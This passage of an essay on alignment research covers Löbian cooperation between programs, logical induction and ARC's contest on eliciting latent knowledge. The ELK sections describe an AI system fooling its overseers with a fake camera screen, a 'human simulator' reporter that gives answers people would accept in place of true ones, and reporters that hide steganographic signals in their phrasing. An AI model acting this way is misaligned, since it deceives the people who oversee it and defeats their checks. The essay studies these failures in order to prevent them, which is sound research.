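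4. Combining these gives □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

So there are proofs that both programs cooperate. Each program finds the proof it is looking for and cooperates. No matching argument leads to defection, because a FairBot defects only when its search fails, and PA cannot prove that the search will fail without also proving its own consistency. Real programs cannot search forever, but the result holds for limited searches if the limit is high enough.

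Barasz and colleagues credit Slepnev with the first proof. It needed more work to become a publishable argument, and readers helped. In 2012 Slepnev posted part of a draft, *Loebian cooperation, version 2*. A commenter called Twan pointed out that one proof needed slightly more symbols than Slepnev had allowed, and that another step depended on how efficiently proofs could be written in the formal theory. Slepnev accepted both corrections. Twan's comments were brief and addressed exact claims, much like the comments in Polymath1.

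### What provability logic gave the contributors

MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014) describes how the paper came about. In April 2012 LaVictoire thought he had formalised something like timeless decision theory, an informal proposal of Yudkowsky's. The other researchers showed little reaction, so he explained it to several of them in person when he visited the San Francisco area that July. Slepnev then showed him that LaVictoire's program, Masquerade, had a fatal flaw connected with Löb's theorem. LaVictoire fixed it in September by making the program move between formal systems of increasing strength. Slepnev also insisted on results about optimality, so LaVictoire proposed a definition of it and in October found that Masquerade did not meet it.

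The work sped up at a MIRI workshop in April 2013. By adjusting Masquerade, the participants arrived at "modal agents", programs whose behaviour they could describe completely in provability logic. This is a branch of logic with a symbol for "it is provable that" and a few rules for using it. FairBot becomes a single line, with FB(X) meaning that FairBot cooperates with X:

FB(X) ↔ □X(FB).

For any two modal agents, the formulas determine exactly one outcome, and there is a much easier way to find it than searching through proofs. The formulas are evaluated at a series of levels starting at 0. At each level, a sentence counts as provable if it is true at every lower level. Every sentence counts as provable at level 0, because there are no lower levels. The real outcome is the one the agents settle into as the levels rise.

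Against DefectBot, which always defects, FairBot cooperates at level 0, because "DefectBot cooperates" counts as provable there. DefectBot defects at level 0, so that statement no longer counts as provable from level 1 up, and FairBot defects at those levels. Two FairBots cooperate at level 0, and so at every level above it.

At the workshop, Mihály Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, both Google engineers, wrote a program that worked out these outcomes automatically. Anyone with an idea for a new agent could now test it against all the others. Near the end of the workshop, Paul Christiano, then a graduate student in computer science, came up with PrudentBot. FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, although it could earn an extra point by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this by requiring two proofs before it cooperates:

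- a proof in PA that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot;
- a proof that the other program defects against DefectBot, in a stronger system, PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent.

On the ladder, using the stronger system means ignoring level 0 when checking for the second proof. The table gives the move of the program named first.

| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
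|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| FairBot against DefectBot | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |

The ladder also explains why PrudentBot needs the stronger system. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0, so if PrudentBot took that level into account, it would defect against FairBot for cooperating too readily.

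PrudentBot looks simple in hindsight, but LaVictoire recalled in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the June 2013 post introducing the preprint, that the group had found nothing better than Masquerade until it had Barasz and Herreshoff's program. The shared language helped people understand one another, and it also let them try out an idea without first persuading LaVictoire or anyone else that it was promising.

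It also helped people find mistakes. At another workshop in September, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran found that a claim about the limits of these agents was harder to prove than LaVictoire had thought. Herreshoff worked on a repair, but it became so long that LaVictoire removed the proof. In December Benja Fallenstein, a graduate student, noticed that the paper did not adequately show that the outcome of a match depends only on the two formulas, and supplied the missing argument. LaVictoire posted the corrected version in January 2014, more than three years after Slepnev's puzzle.

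### What the cooperation result settled

The theorems answered Slepnev's question, but the researchers had started by asking more broadly how a rational agent should decide. Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results implied that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents would cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, and answered "no, not yet". Real agents cannot reliably exchange perfect copies of their source code, and the searches might take impossibly long. LaVictoire described the framework as a toy universe for studying ideas from decision theory.

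The group also looked for a satisfactory definition of the best agent and could not find one. One obstacle is an agent they called TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. TrollBot therefore cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against PrudentBot, so no sensible agent does best against every opponent. One could exclude such perverse opponents, but someone would have to decide which ones count as perverse. The participants could compute the result of any match, but they could not use those results to decide which matches should count.

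Other researchers have nevertheless been able to use the result as a component of their own work. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) cites a 2019 paper by Andrew Critch in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, which extended Löb's theorem to reasoners with limited resources. The appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the FairBot argument to show that two such programs are in equilibrium.

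Competitors in tournaments have found methods that take less computation. In the AXRP interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the host, Daniel Filan, recalled taking part in a tournament of open-source programs. Many entrants checked whether the opponent's code contained a string that, taken alone, would mean "I will cooperate with you". Filan did not think this quite made sense, but said that such tricks could be better than nothing for a program that cannot do much computation.

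### Logical induction

The researchers had an exact puzzle from the beginning for FairBot, but not for logical uncertainty, the kind a reasoner has about a remote digit of π. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, write that a major obstacle had been that "it's not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution". Philosophers and mathematicians had been listing desirable properties since at least 1950, and the paper collects seventeen. For example, the method should be computable, and when it gives claims a probability of 30 per cent, about 30 per cent of them should be true. Some are incompatible, because no computable method can be logically consistent in the long run and also always become certain of a general claim after seeing every example of it.

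Garrabrant and colleagues propose treating probabilities as prices. Each mathematical sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70 per cent. The prices change daily as a slow process, such as a community of mathematicians, proves more theorems. Roughly, the prices are reasonable if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

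The exact version needs some notation:

- *P*ₙ(φ) is the price of sentence φ on day *n*.
- *D*ₙ is the set of sentences proved by day *n*.
- *T*ₙ is the trader's position from day *n*. Buying *s* shares of φ contributes *s* × (φ − *P*ₙ(φ)), where φ is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. A negative *s* means selling.
- *W* is a way of labelling every sentence true or false that makes everything in *D*ₙ true and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not".

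*W*(*T*₁ + ... + *T*ₙ) is then the trader's net worth on day *n* if *W* is correct. A trader exploits the market if the set of all such values,

{ *W*(*T*₁ + ... + *T*ₙ) : *n* ≥ 1, *W* consistent with *D*ₙ },

has a lower bound but no upper bound. The market is a logical inductor if no trader exploits it whose strategy for day *n* takes a number of steps polynomial in *n* to compute.

Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader's net worth could have been as low as about −$50 before then. From that day on, each share is certainly worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents on every share and the total grows forever. The trader has exploited the market, so the market is not a logical inductor.

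Similar arguments prove many of the desired properties. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high, so a logical inductor's prices must converge. If an efficient program keeps generating true claims that are very hard to prove, a trader could profit by buying them whenever their prices were low, so the market must come to price the claims highly long before their proofs are found.

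Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to meet only two of the seventeen requirements, that it be computable and that nobody can exploit it in practice, and proved that ten others follow. They call the account theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical, because the algorithm is very inefficient, most of its guarantees apply only in the long run, and it cannot identify which questions are worth thinking about. In *Stuff That's Happened*, Aaronson told readers of his complexity-theory blog that the paper was aimed directly at a question they had often raised.

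### How Garrabrant's group found the criterion

Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction* begins in 2013 with a proposal for spreading probability over mathematical theories. Garrabrant described it to Abram Demski, whom he knew from a local LessWrong meet-up and who, by luck, was almost the only other person working on the problem. Demski said that it was either wrong or equivalent to his own method, which Garrabrant later decided was better. They started a small group in April 2014, but abandoned the proposal after realising that learning "A implies B" could greatly lower the probability it assigned to B.

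That August they visited MIRI, and soon afterwards Garrabrant set the group a more exact task, the "Benford test". Consider a sequence of numbers too large to calculate. If their first digits look random to any fast program, and about 30 per cent of them are 1s, a good reasoner should learn to give each claim "the first digit is 1" a probability of about 30 per cent. The group failed for six months. In March 2015 Garrabrant found an ugly algorithm that passed, but its probabilities for a single sentence did not obviously settle down over time. Demski's method had the opposite strength, since its probabilities did settle into a consistent whole. Garrabrant next wanted to find one algorithm that did both.

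In February 2016, while walking to work, Garrabrant realised that both requirements were special cases of one idea, that no gambler should be able to turn a limited stake into unlimited winnings. One type of gambler could profit from an algorithm that failed the Benford test, and another type could profit from an algorithm whose beliefs were inconsistent in the long run.

Jessica Taylor, a colleague at MIRI, then supplied an important piece, a way to price sentences about the market itself, such as "this sentence is true if and only if its price is below 50 cents". At 49 cents the sentence is true, so traders want to buy it, but at 50 cents it is false, so they want to sell. If traders can switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price satisfies them. Taylor pointed out that the group could require each trader's strategy to change continuously with the prices. The trader must then neither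 buy nor sell at some price in between, and the market can use that price. Garrabrant and Taylor proved the central result the same day.

This history partly supports the view that a new concept comes from one person's changing idea of a problem, since Garrabrant worked towards this one for over two years. But Demski had provided half of what the concept unified, and Taylor could complete the proof within hours because both of them knew the mathematics. The familiarity of gambling arguments also helped. Since the 1930s, philosophers had defended ordinary probability theory with "Dutch book" arguments, which show that a person with inconsistent beliefs will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. Garrabrant and colleagues call these arguments a key inspiration.

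The work on logical induction was much less open than a Polymath project. Garrabrant published intermediate results on a research forum, but the group spent six months after February 2016 cleaning up the theory. For much of that time, its members were unsure whether to make it public. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced it in September.

Changing to a new language also had a drawback. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* describes how MIRI's research moved from proofs to probabilistic predictions. In the new framework, Löb's theorem was less of an obstacle to agents trusting their own reasoning, but the researchers lost the argument that had made FairBots cooperate and had to look for another way to get cooperation.

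### Embedded agency and the meaning of "if"

FairBot has to predict a program that is predicting FairBot, and a logical inductor sets prices for sentences about its own prices. Both are simple examples of problems in embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they try to understand and change. Demski and Garrabrant popularised the term in 2018. Researchers in this area have had trouble agreeing on a meaning for "counterfactual", a statement about what would happen if an agent did something it may not actually do.

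Such statements are puzzling for an embedded agent. Suppose a program must take either $5 or $10. Its code already determines which it will take, so supposing it takes the other is like supposing 7 is even. Contributors have meant at least three things by "what would happen if I took the other".

In early work on updateless decision theory, Wei Dai, Slepnev and others proposed treating the statement as an implication that the program could prove. This can make the program choose badly. Suppose the program first looks for a proof of the sentence S: "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. If S is provable, the program takes the $5. The first half of S is then true, and so is the second half, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So PA proves □S → S, and by Löb's theorem,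 the same theorem that made two FairBots cooperate, it proves S. The program finds the proof and takes the smaller sum.

Vladimir Nesov, a graduate student in Moscow, found a repair in 2011 called the chicken rule. If the program proves that it will not take some action, it immediately takes that action. This blocks the bad proof but leaves open what the "if" should mean.

Barasz and colleagues used the word differently. They wrote that provability offers "a genuine framework for counterfactual reasoning", but FairBot only checks whether the other program provably cooperates. It never evaluates what would happen if it acted differently. In *Logical Induction*, the nearest equivalent is a conditional probability, the price of one sentence given another. This works well when the condition might be true, but it is less clear what happens when the condition is provably false, such as the claim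 that a deterministic program takes an action it does not take. Garrabrant and colleagues note that mathematicians can give sensible answers even then. Asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, they might say that certain unusual elliptic curves would exist, rather than that everything would follow. Garrabrant and colleagues called it "interesting but unclear" whether logical inductors can do the same.

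Progress on one of these meanings may therefore not help with the others. Mathematicians misunderstand one another too, but they can usually sort it out. In the discussion of Slepnev's 2012 draft, a commenter said that a result about Nash equilibria was already well known. Slepnev thought this was a claim about the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where it would be false. Others explained that it was about repeated games and games in which players can read each other's code, and somebody cited a textbook. The only remaining question was how much the players valued future rounds. No textbook had a definition of a counterfactual for embedded agents that could have settled the other disagreement in the same way.

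The names of the theories were vague as well. According to MIRI's history, Slepnev's post of December 2011 gave arguably the first formal model of updateless decision theory, though some researchers would choose a post from August 2010. They could all read the mathematics in both posts, but they had not settled how much of Dai's informal idea a model had to capture.

### Collaboration in 2025 and 2026

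Researchers now have more places to work together. The Agent Foundations Forum, where Garrabrant had posted, started around 2015. According to the EA Forum, the AI Alignment Forum replaced it in 2018, aiming to let established researchers discuss new ideas and to bring in newcomers. In March 2025 researchers held an agent-foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon University, and Altair's research group, Dovetail, has run a fellowship. The conference and fellowship are more like the workshops behind the 2014 paper than like Polymath, because people spend days or months learning one another's vocabulary.

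Researchers outside agent foundations have also continued to work on cooperation between AI systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes how researchers put four ways of encouraging cooperation into a common formalism, using proof ideas that others had developed separately for each. They proved that if every player strictly prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, any of the four can make that outcome stable. The theorem did not establish whether a language model would recognise the cooperative equilibrium or carry it out correctly, so they then ran experiments.

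### Were these successes just mathematics?

A sceptic could say that the FairBot theorem and logical induction are ordinary mathematics that happened to interest people worried about AI, so their success gives us no more evidence about conceptual alignment research than Polymath1's does. This is largely right about the proofs, because Twan, Easwaran and Fallenstein could correct the work on cooperation without having any view about AI, and the contributors took their shared language from logicians who had developed it for other reasons.

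It is less convincing as an account of the definitions. Slepnev began with an informal strategy and had to decide how to express "expect" as a search for proofs. Garrabrant's main contribution was a success condition for a problem that had lacked one. No proof can establish that such a definition is right, but other people can partly test it. The logical induction criterion passed an unusually good test, because it implied ten properties that researchers had wanted for separate reasons, many of them long before the criterion existed. Someone who cares most about efficiency can still reject it.

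However, the contributors made these conceptual steps in private rather than through a public exchange of short comments. Slepnev wrote the program before posting it, a group in one room developed modal agents, and Garrabrant discussed the new criterion with colleagues in an office. The online discussions were more useful for correcting ideas than for producing them. This may be partly because so few people were working on the problems. LaVictoire's posts received little reaction in 2012, perhaps because his readers lacked the language to respond or because there were too few of them.

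## Checkable steps: proposals and counterexamples in eliciting latent knowledge

LaVictoire's posts may have drawn little response in 2012 because so few people were working on his problem. Ten years later the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, held a prize contest to attract more people to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). ARC was led by Paul Christiano, who had devised PrudentBot in 2013. He and his colleagues judged a proposal by trying to describe a single case in which it would fail. The contest is therefore a good test of whether conceptual alignment research can have checkable steps.

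### The guarded diamond

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. It has a camera and many devices for stopping thieves. The devices are too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system chooses the building's actions. The main part of the system is a predictor, which takes some camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, a model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video the model rates as good.

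Some actions lead to a good-looking video without protecting the diamond. For example, a plan might let a thief take the diamond and cover the camera with a screen showing it still in place. To predict the video, the predictor must have somehow taken the screen into account, and in that sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone. Extra cameras would help only until the system found a plan that fooled them all.

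To learn what is really happening, Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People train the reporter on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in harder ones.

But two different reporters would do equally well in training. The direct translator puts the predictor's conclusions into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

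| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays safe | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a fake screen | The diamond | No | Yes |

People can supply reliable training answers only for the first two rows, where the two reporters agree, so training does not favor the honest one. If the people make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it copies those mistakes. Asking the reporter whether it is honest doesn't help either. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* includes an imaginary conversation in which a system that calculates what the questioner is most likely to believe answers yes to this question.

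How easy the direct translator is to learn depends on how the predictor represents the world, even though the predictor has already worked out what is happening. If the predictor records what is at every position in space, the reporter can find the diamond by looking through the positions. But if it uses concepts that no human has, translation could be extremely complicated, while simulating a person would be no harder than before. An ontology is the set of basic concepts a model uses, and Christiano and colleagues call the search for the right correspondence between the predictor's concepts and human ones "ontology identification". Most of the counterexamples in the contest relied on cases where simulating a person is simpler and faster than translating.

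### A game between a builder and a breaker

ARC's researchers describe their method as a game between a "builder" and a "breaker", although one person can play both parts.

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works and how people label the training data.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy ought to produce in that world.
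4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's world is inconsistent or implausible. If this succeeds, the breaker looks for another case. If not, the builder needs a new strategy.

In one round, the builder suggests having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then supply the training answers. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitated this observer would answer incorrectly and be penalized in training. The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates an observer who checks all hundred. This reporter does as well in training as the direct translator, but will miss an attack that exploits physics no human understands.

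The builder next suggests having AI assistants teach people the missing physics. The breaker replies that ordinary training might discover such facts with far less computation than any process people can follow. Training assistants that could explain everything the vault's AI knows might then take much more computation than training that AI itself. This counts as a failure because the builder has to find a strategy that needs only a little more computation than ordinary training. If it needed much more, developers could be tempted to do without it.

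The strategy also has to work in the worst case, however the predictor thinks. Christiano and colleagues fear that a method suited to today's systems could stop working soon after AI systems outsmart people, leaving little time to find another. The standard has a practical advantage because, as Christiano explains in *My research methodology*, it is often easier to think of one story in which an algorithm fails than to work out how it will behave in practice. The breaker needs only one possible failure to refute the claim that a strategy always works, whereas testing a claim that it usually works would take experiments or some estimate of how common the bad cases were. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, an essay on using the method to clarify concepts more generally, allows any such counterexample, "no matter how improbable".

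The breaker has to describe a case in which the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. A thief swapping the diamond for a convincing fake is a clear case. A borderline case, in which people could reasonably argue about whether the diamond was still "in the room", would not count. These conditions let ARC's researchers work without a formal definition of knowledge, because nobody needs to settle the borderline cases as long as every strategy has a clear failure. One of the researchers wrote in the comments on *ARC's first technical report*, the December 2021 announcement of the ELK report, that the definitions were more satisfactory for judging counterexamples than they would be as formal definitions.

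Christiano and colleagues compare a loosely described counterexample to an informal proof, which mathematicians accept because they expect to be able to fill in the details, though they may be wrong. Christiano once described an AI system that predicts everything by simulating the world at the level of atoms, then noticed that the story was inconsistent because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. He repaired the story by giving the AI a coarser model that was still alien to people, and concluded that this failure was "probably" possible. Polymath1's participants did not need to qualify their claim that the twelve words refuted their conjecture.

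A good counterexample refutes a strategy, but a strategy with no known counterexample may still have one that nobody has found. Anyone competent can check a finished proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, whereas ARC was looking for a strategy for which its researchers could not think of a counterexample, and whether they could think of one depended on how hard they looked and how inventive they were.

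### The contest and its results

ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022) offered $5,000 to $50,000 for strategies that handled every counterexample ARC had published. A proposal could win without solving ELK if ARC would need a new counterexample to defeat it. It could also win if ARC already knew the idea, because the contest was partly meant to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. The highest prize was for a proposal that ARC had not considered and that either seemed sufficiently promising or needed a new idea to break.

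In the first round, for entries submitted before 14 January, ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Sam Marks received the largest prize, $20,000. Jacob Hilton, who won one prize alone and shared another with Holly Mandel, later became ARC's vice-president of research.

The contest drew 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000. Several entries contained tricks, perspectives or counterexamples that were new to ARC's researchers, but most explored approaches the researchers had already considered. The researchers wrote that they had underestimated how much the proposals would converge.

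This convergence weakens the argument that a larger group has a wider range of ideas. However, the entrants had all read the same report, which described ARC's own attempts, and the contest rules had steered them towards strategies that looked inside the model. The convergence also counts against the view that only someone who shares the originator's sense of the problem can make a sensible move. People outside ARC learned the problem from a document within weeks and found many of the same moves as its researchers.

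### One family of proposals, move by move

Some entrants noticed that a human simulator gives the same answers whether the diamond is safe or a thief has perfectly hidden its disappearance, while a direct translator's answers differ. They therefore proposed rewarding reporters for answers that vary more with the predictor's internal state. But a bad reporter could vary its answers without making them true, by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many situations that would fit the video.

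A better idea from entrants was to train a second AI system to use the reporter's answers for some task, most often guessing the predictor's internal state, and to reward the reporter if its answers helped. Honest answers ought to help because they describe the situation simply, while answers based on random choices might be too hard for a system with limited computing power to decode.

ARC's first counterexample was steganography, hiding a message inside innocent-looking text. The reporter could choose between "The diamond is in the room" and "The room contains the diamond" to send the second system a private signal. It could also invent answers to questions that people could not check. Suppose there are ten such questions, and the true answer to each is "yes" 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Ten honest answers carry about 4.7 bits of information, because they are mostly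 predictable. If the reporter uses the answers as a code, they can carry 10 bits, so the code can be more useful to the second system than the truth.

Entrants tried to close these channels. Some removed information that did not affect an answer's meaning, or allowed only a small set of answers. Others required the answers to be consistent with one another, so that a reporter could not invent each one separately and would need to hide its message in a complete and believable account of the world, which might take far more computation.

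ARC's second counterexample was a world in which the reporter could still easily encode information in consistent answers. If nothing else depends on what is happening on the far side of the moon, the reporter can give any answer about it without contradicting itself. An entrant can forbid irrelevant questions, but similar freedom remains in the cases that matter. When a thief may have tampered with the camera, the video cannot determine everything that happened behind the screen, so the reporter can use even its answer about whether there was tampering as part of the code.

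ARC's researchers believed that a reporter could nearly always hide information in its phrasing, so an entry that failed for this reason received only an honourable mention. Hiding a message in a consistent account required a further pessimistic assumption about the world, so entries that forced ARC to make that assumption won prizes. In this family, each reply addressed the previous one, and the entrants' repairs made the breaker's task harder. The final counterexample is weaker than the first because, as ARC's researchers acknowledged, encoding a message in this way might not always be computationally feasible, though they could imagine cases where it was.

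### How reliable were the refutations?

ARC admitted that it had made "many fuzzy judgment calls" and had used slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It apologised for its mistakes but did not have time to correct them. One difficulty was deciding whether a counterexample was new. For example, some entrants found new ways to penalise a reporter for using too much of the predictor's internal state. The counterexample that defeated these proposals had the same structure as one in the ELK report but was technically different, so it was unclear whether the proposals had handled all the published counterexamples. ARC did not have to decide in most of these cases, because the proposals had other ingredients that required a more complex counterexample.

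Another counterexample might not have worked at all. Some entrants proposed compressing the predictor's state so that a reporter could still answer questions but could not reconstruct the video. ARC countered with a compression method that would rely on simulating a person, but conceded that it was unclear whether any computer could carry it out. The most obvious version would have to list every possible world.

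One entrant disputed ARC's response to a proposal that worked backwards from answers. It involved training a model to generate the predictor's internal state, *z*, from a question *Q* and an answer *A*. To answer a new question, the system would choose the *A* that maximised

P(*A* | *Q*) × P(*z* | *Q*, *A*).

By Bayes' rule, this is the most probable answer given the question and the predictor's state. The entrant expected the honest version to be simpler because it could map the word "diamond" directly to the predictor's representation of a diamond, while a dishonest version would also have to work out when people would be fooled.

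ARC had grouped the proposal with those that rewarded answers useful to another AI. The entrant objected that steganography was irrelevant, because nothing in the proposal rewarded a reporter for packing information into its answers. An ARC researcher replied with a different counterexample, based on one interpretation of the proposal, and asked for details. After several more exchanges, it emerged that the researcher had been looking at the entrant's second submission and the entrant was defending the fifth.

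The researcher then agreed that this version seemed more promising than those that steganography could defeat, but sketched a new counterexample. In it, the model generates evidence of tampering before it generates what really happened. After generating that evidence, the model no longer treats the human answer as correct. The researcher warned that this was "not yet a formal description" and promised to think about it further. The entrant posted an objection and later withdrew it.

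The discussion made progress only after both people were talking about the same algorithm. Twan could correct Slepnev's 2012 draft because its symbols specified the claim. In this discussion, a few sentences of English covered several possible algorithms, and the researcher had a different answer for each. When ARC refuted a whole family of proposals, it risked refuting a version that no entrant had meant.

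The same entrant raised a second objection, which the worst-case standard settled. Some people had proposed penalising a reporter if another system could easily adapt it to predict human behaviour. ARC replied that a human simulator might scramble its own workings so thoroughly that nobody could adapt it. The entrant pointed out that known methods of scrambling programs were very impractical. In a 2017 implementation, scrambling a function that only checks whether 32 inputs are all true took 23.5 minutes and produced 11.6 gigabytes.

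An ARC researcher answered that scrambling should increase the computation needed by a constant factor, while the gap between simulating a person and translating could be as large as the breaker liked. If scrambling makes the human simulator use a million times more computation, the breaker can choose a world in which honest translation takes a billion times more than simulation, and training still favors the dishonest reporter. The entrant accepted that this counterexample was sufficient under the contest rules, but still expected scrambling to fail in practice.

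The worst-case standard let two people agree that a proposal had failed while still disagreeing about whether it would work on a real system. This is close to what a checkable step should do, since neither had to trust the other's intuition. But the refutation shows only that the strategy fails in a scenario that might not be real, so ARC may have discarded a useful strategy.

### Did refutations build up as lemmas do?

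A lemma is valuable because later proofs can use it, and ARC designed the contest so that counterexamples would be useful in a similar way. If several people submitted similar ideas, ARC could publish the idea and its counterexample, and later entrants would have to address the counterexample. ARC had already done this with four earlier proposals, for which it retrospectively awarded $11,000. Its summary of the contest then organised about 90 per cent of the entries by the counterexamples that defeated them. Four examples follow.

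| Proposal | Reason for hope | Case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise a reporter that others could adapt to predict people | A human simulator contains a model of a person | The reporter scrambles that model |
| Require answers to change gradually when the predictor's state does | A human simulator changes its answer abruptly when a fake screen goes up too fast for the camera to catch | The predictor stores sentences, in which adding "not" reverses the meaning |
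| Limit how much of the predictor's state a reporter uses | A human simulator needs to know what the video will show | It takes less information to tell what people will believe than what is true |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | Updating an honest reporter is easier than replacing it | A stronger predictor adds an entirely new way of making predictions |

ARC used some of these cases repeatedly. The third case comes from a story in the ELK report about a careful thief who makes the camera show the diamond for ever before deciding whether to steal it. Once the camera is altered, the predictor can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, before it can predict whether the theft will happen. A reporter trained to answer quickly could stop there and say that the diamond is safe. ARC used the same idea against several contest entries and modelled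 its reply to the entrant's backwards-working proposal on it. The scrambling argument also defeated more than one family.

Yet people could not reuse these counterexamples without rechecking them. Somebody had to show that each one still worked against a new strategy, and small changes could matter. A lemma also contributes to a proof, while a list of failures leads to a solution only if the failures suggest something better or rule out every alternative. ARC's list did neither, though it gave entrants a more demanding test. No one could say how many of the possible strategies it covered.

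The best evidence that the failures reflected a general problem came four years later. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider an AI system that answers questions about the weather. Its developers can check its answers about temperature, rainfall and wind, but cannot observe whether the sun was shining, so they cannot reward it according to whether its answers about sunshine are true. An honest system and one that predicts which answers the developers would accept can both do perfectly in training. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback on a system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct.

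ARC had reached a similar conclusion informally when its contest rules warned entrants that better data would probably not be enough, and that they would have to penalise some aspect of the reporter's structure. The theorem turns that suspicion into a result others can use without going through each failed strategy. But it does not cover strategies that inspect a model's internal workings, as many of the contest entries did. Friedl and colleagues also let each question name a variable in a given model of the environment, which sets aside the difficulty of matching human concepts to alien ones. They wrote that the field had so far "lacked a precise formal framework" for ELK, which by then had been studied for more than four years.

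The vocabulary has lasted better. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes a way to train language models under varying standards of oversight, still explains ELK by contrasting a direct translator with a human simulator. ARC gave later researchers a useful common way to describe the problem, though it brought them no nearer to a strategy that works in every case.

### Separate entries and public comments

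The contest drew 197 entries but was less collaborative than a Polymath project. Entrants sent their proposals to ARC in separate documents, and ARC summarised them after the deadline without publishing them all. The contest rewarded people for going away and returning with polished results, which Gowers had asked Polymath participants not to do. It tested whether many people searching in parallel would find something that a few had missed.

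Secrecy probably contributed to the repetition. An entrant could spend days developing a popular idea without knowing that ten others had done the same. In a public thread, the second person to have the idea could have started from the counterexample to the first person's proposal. On the other hand, because entrants worked separately, copying can't explain why they converged.

A more open discussion had taken place in December 2021, in the comments on ARC's announcement. Ramana Kumar posted a "somewhat underdeveloped" proposal, hoping somebody could break it quickly. Kumar suggested having the vault's AI propose experiments that would reveal its own tricks, and rewarding it when people confidently expected the wrong result. Mark Xu, who co-wrote the report, replied that a system with superhuman knowledge could always find an experiment that surprised people, even if it had protected the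 diamond. For example, it might know that mixing a thousand chemicals would produce proteins that copied themselves. Somebody else suggested that the AI might replace the person meant to carry out the experiment. Kumar accepted that these problems seemed real and needed more thought.

In another exchange, Scott Viteri restated the ELK problem in mathematical notation to check that he had understood it. A second commenter built on this to propose measuring the distance between the machine's picture of a situation and the nearest one that people understood, so that the system could avoid unfamiliar situations. An ARC researcher countered with a box that feeds the camera exactly what people expect to see, which would be at distance zero from a safe situation. The commenter thanked the researcher for playing the breaker, then argued that real events might disturb the box and that a good predictor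 would foresee this. They then discussed how hard it would be for an AI to protect the box. These were short, unfinished contributions that other people could improve or attack, as Gowers had wanted.

In a comment on ARC's announcement of the first-round winners, one winner of a retrospective prize estimated that they would have been half as likely to have their idea without an earlier comment by Viteri. To divide the prize, they used the Shapley value, which gives each person a share based on what they add, averaged over every order in which people could join. If the idea is worth 1 with both people, it is worth 1/2 with the winner alone and nothing with Viteri alone. Viteri therefore adds nothing by joining first and 1/2 by joining second, an average of 1/4. The winner suggested giving Viteri 25 per cent of the prize and believed that ARC had done so.

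This is good evidence that one person's comment helped another form a proposal. It is weaker evidence that the contest encouraged such exchanges, because the comment came before the contest and sharing the money was the winner's own idea. The winner looked forward to the proposals and counterexamples being published so that people could "continue to build on each others' ideas in the open".

### What became of ARC's optimism

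In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues expected to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards solving ELK or towards understanding clearly why it was hard. Christiano gave about a 50 per cent chance that a worst-case solution was possible, and a 25 per cent chance that major progress within a year would change their picture of the problem.

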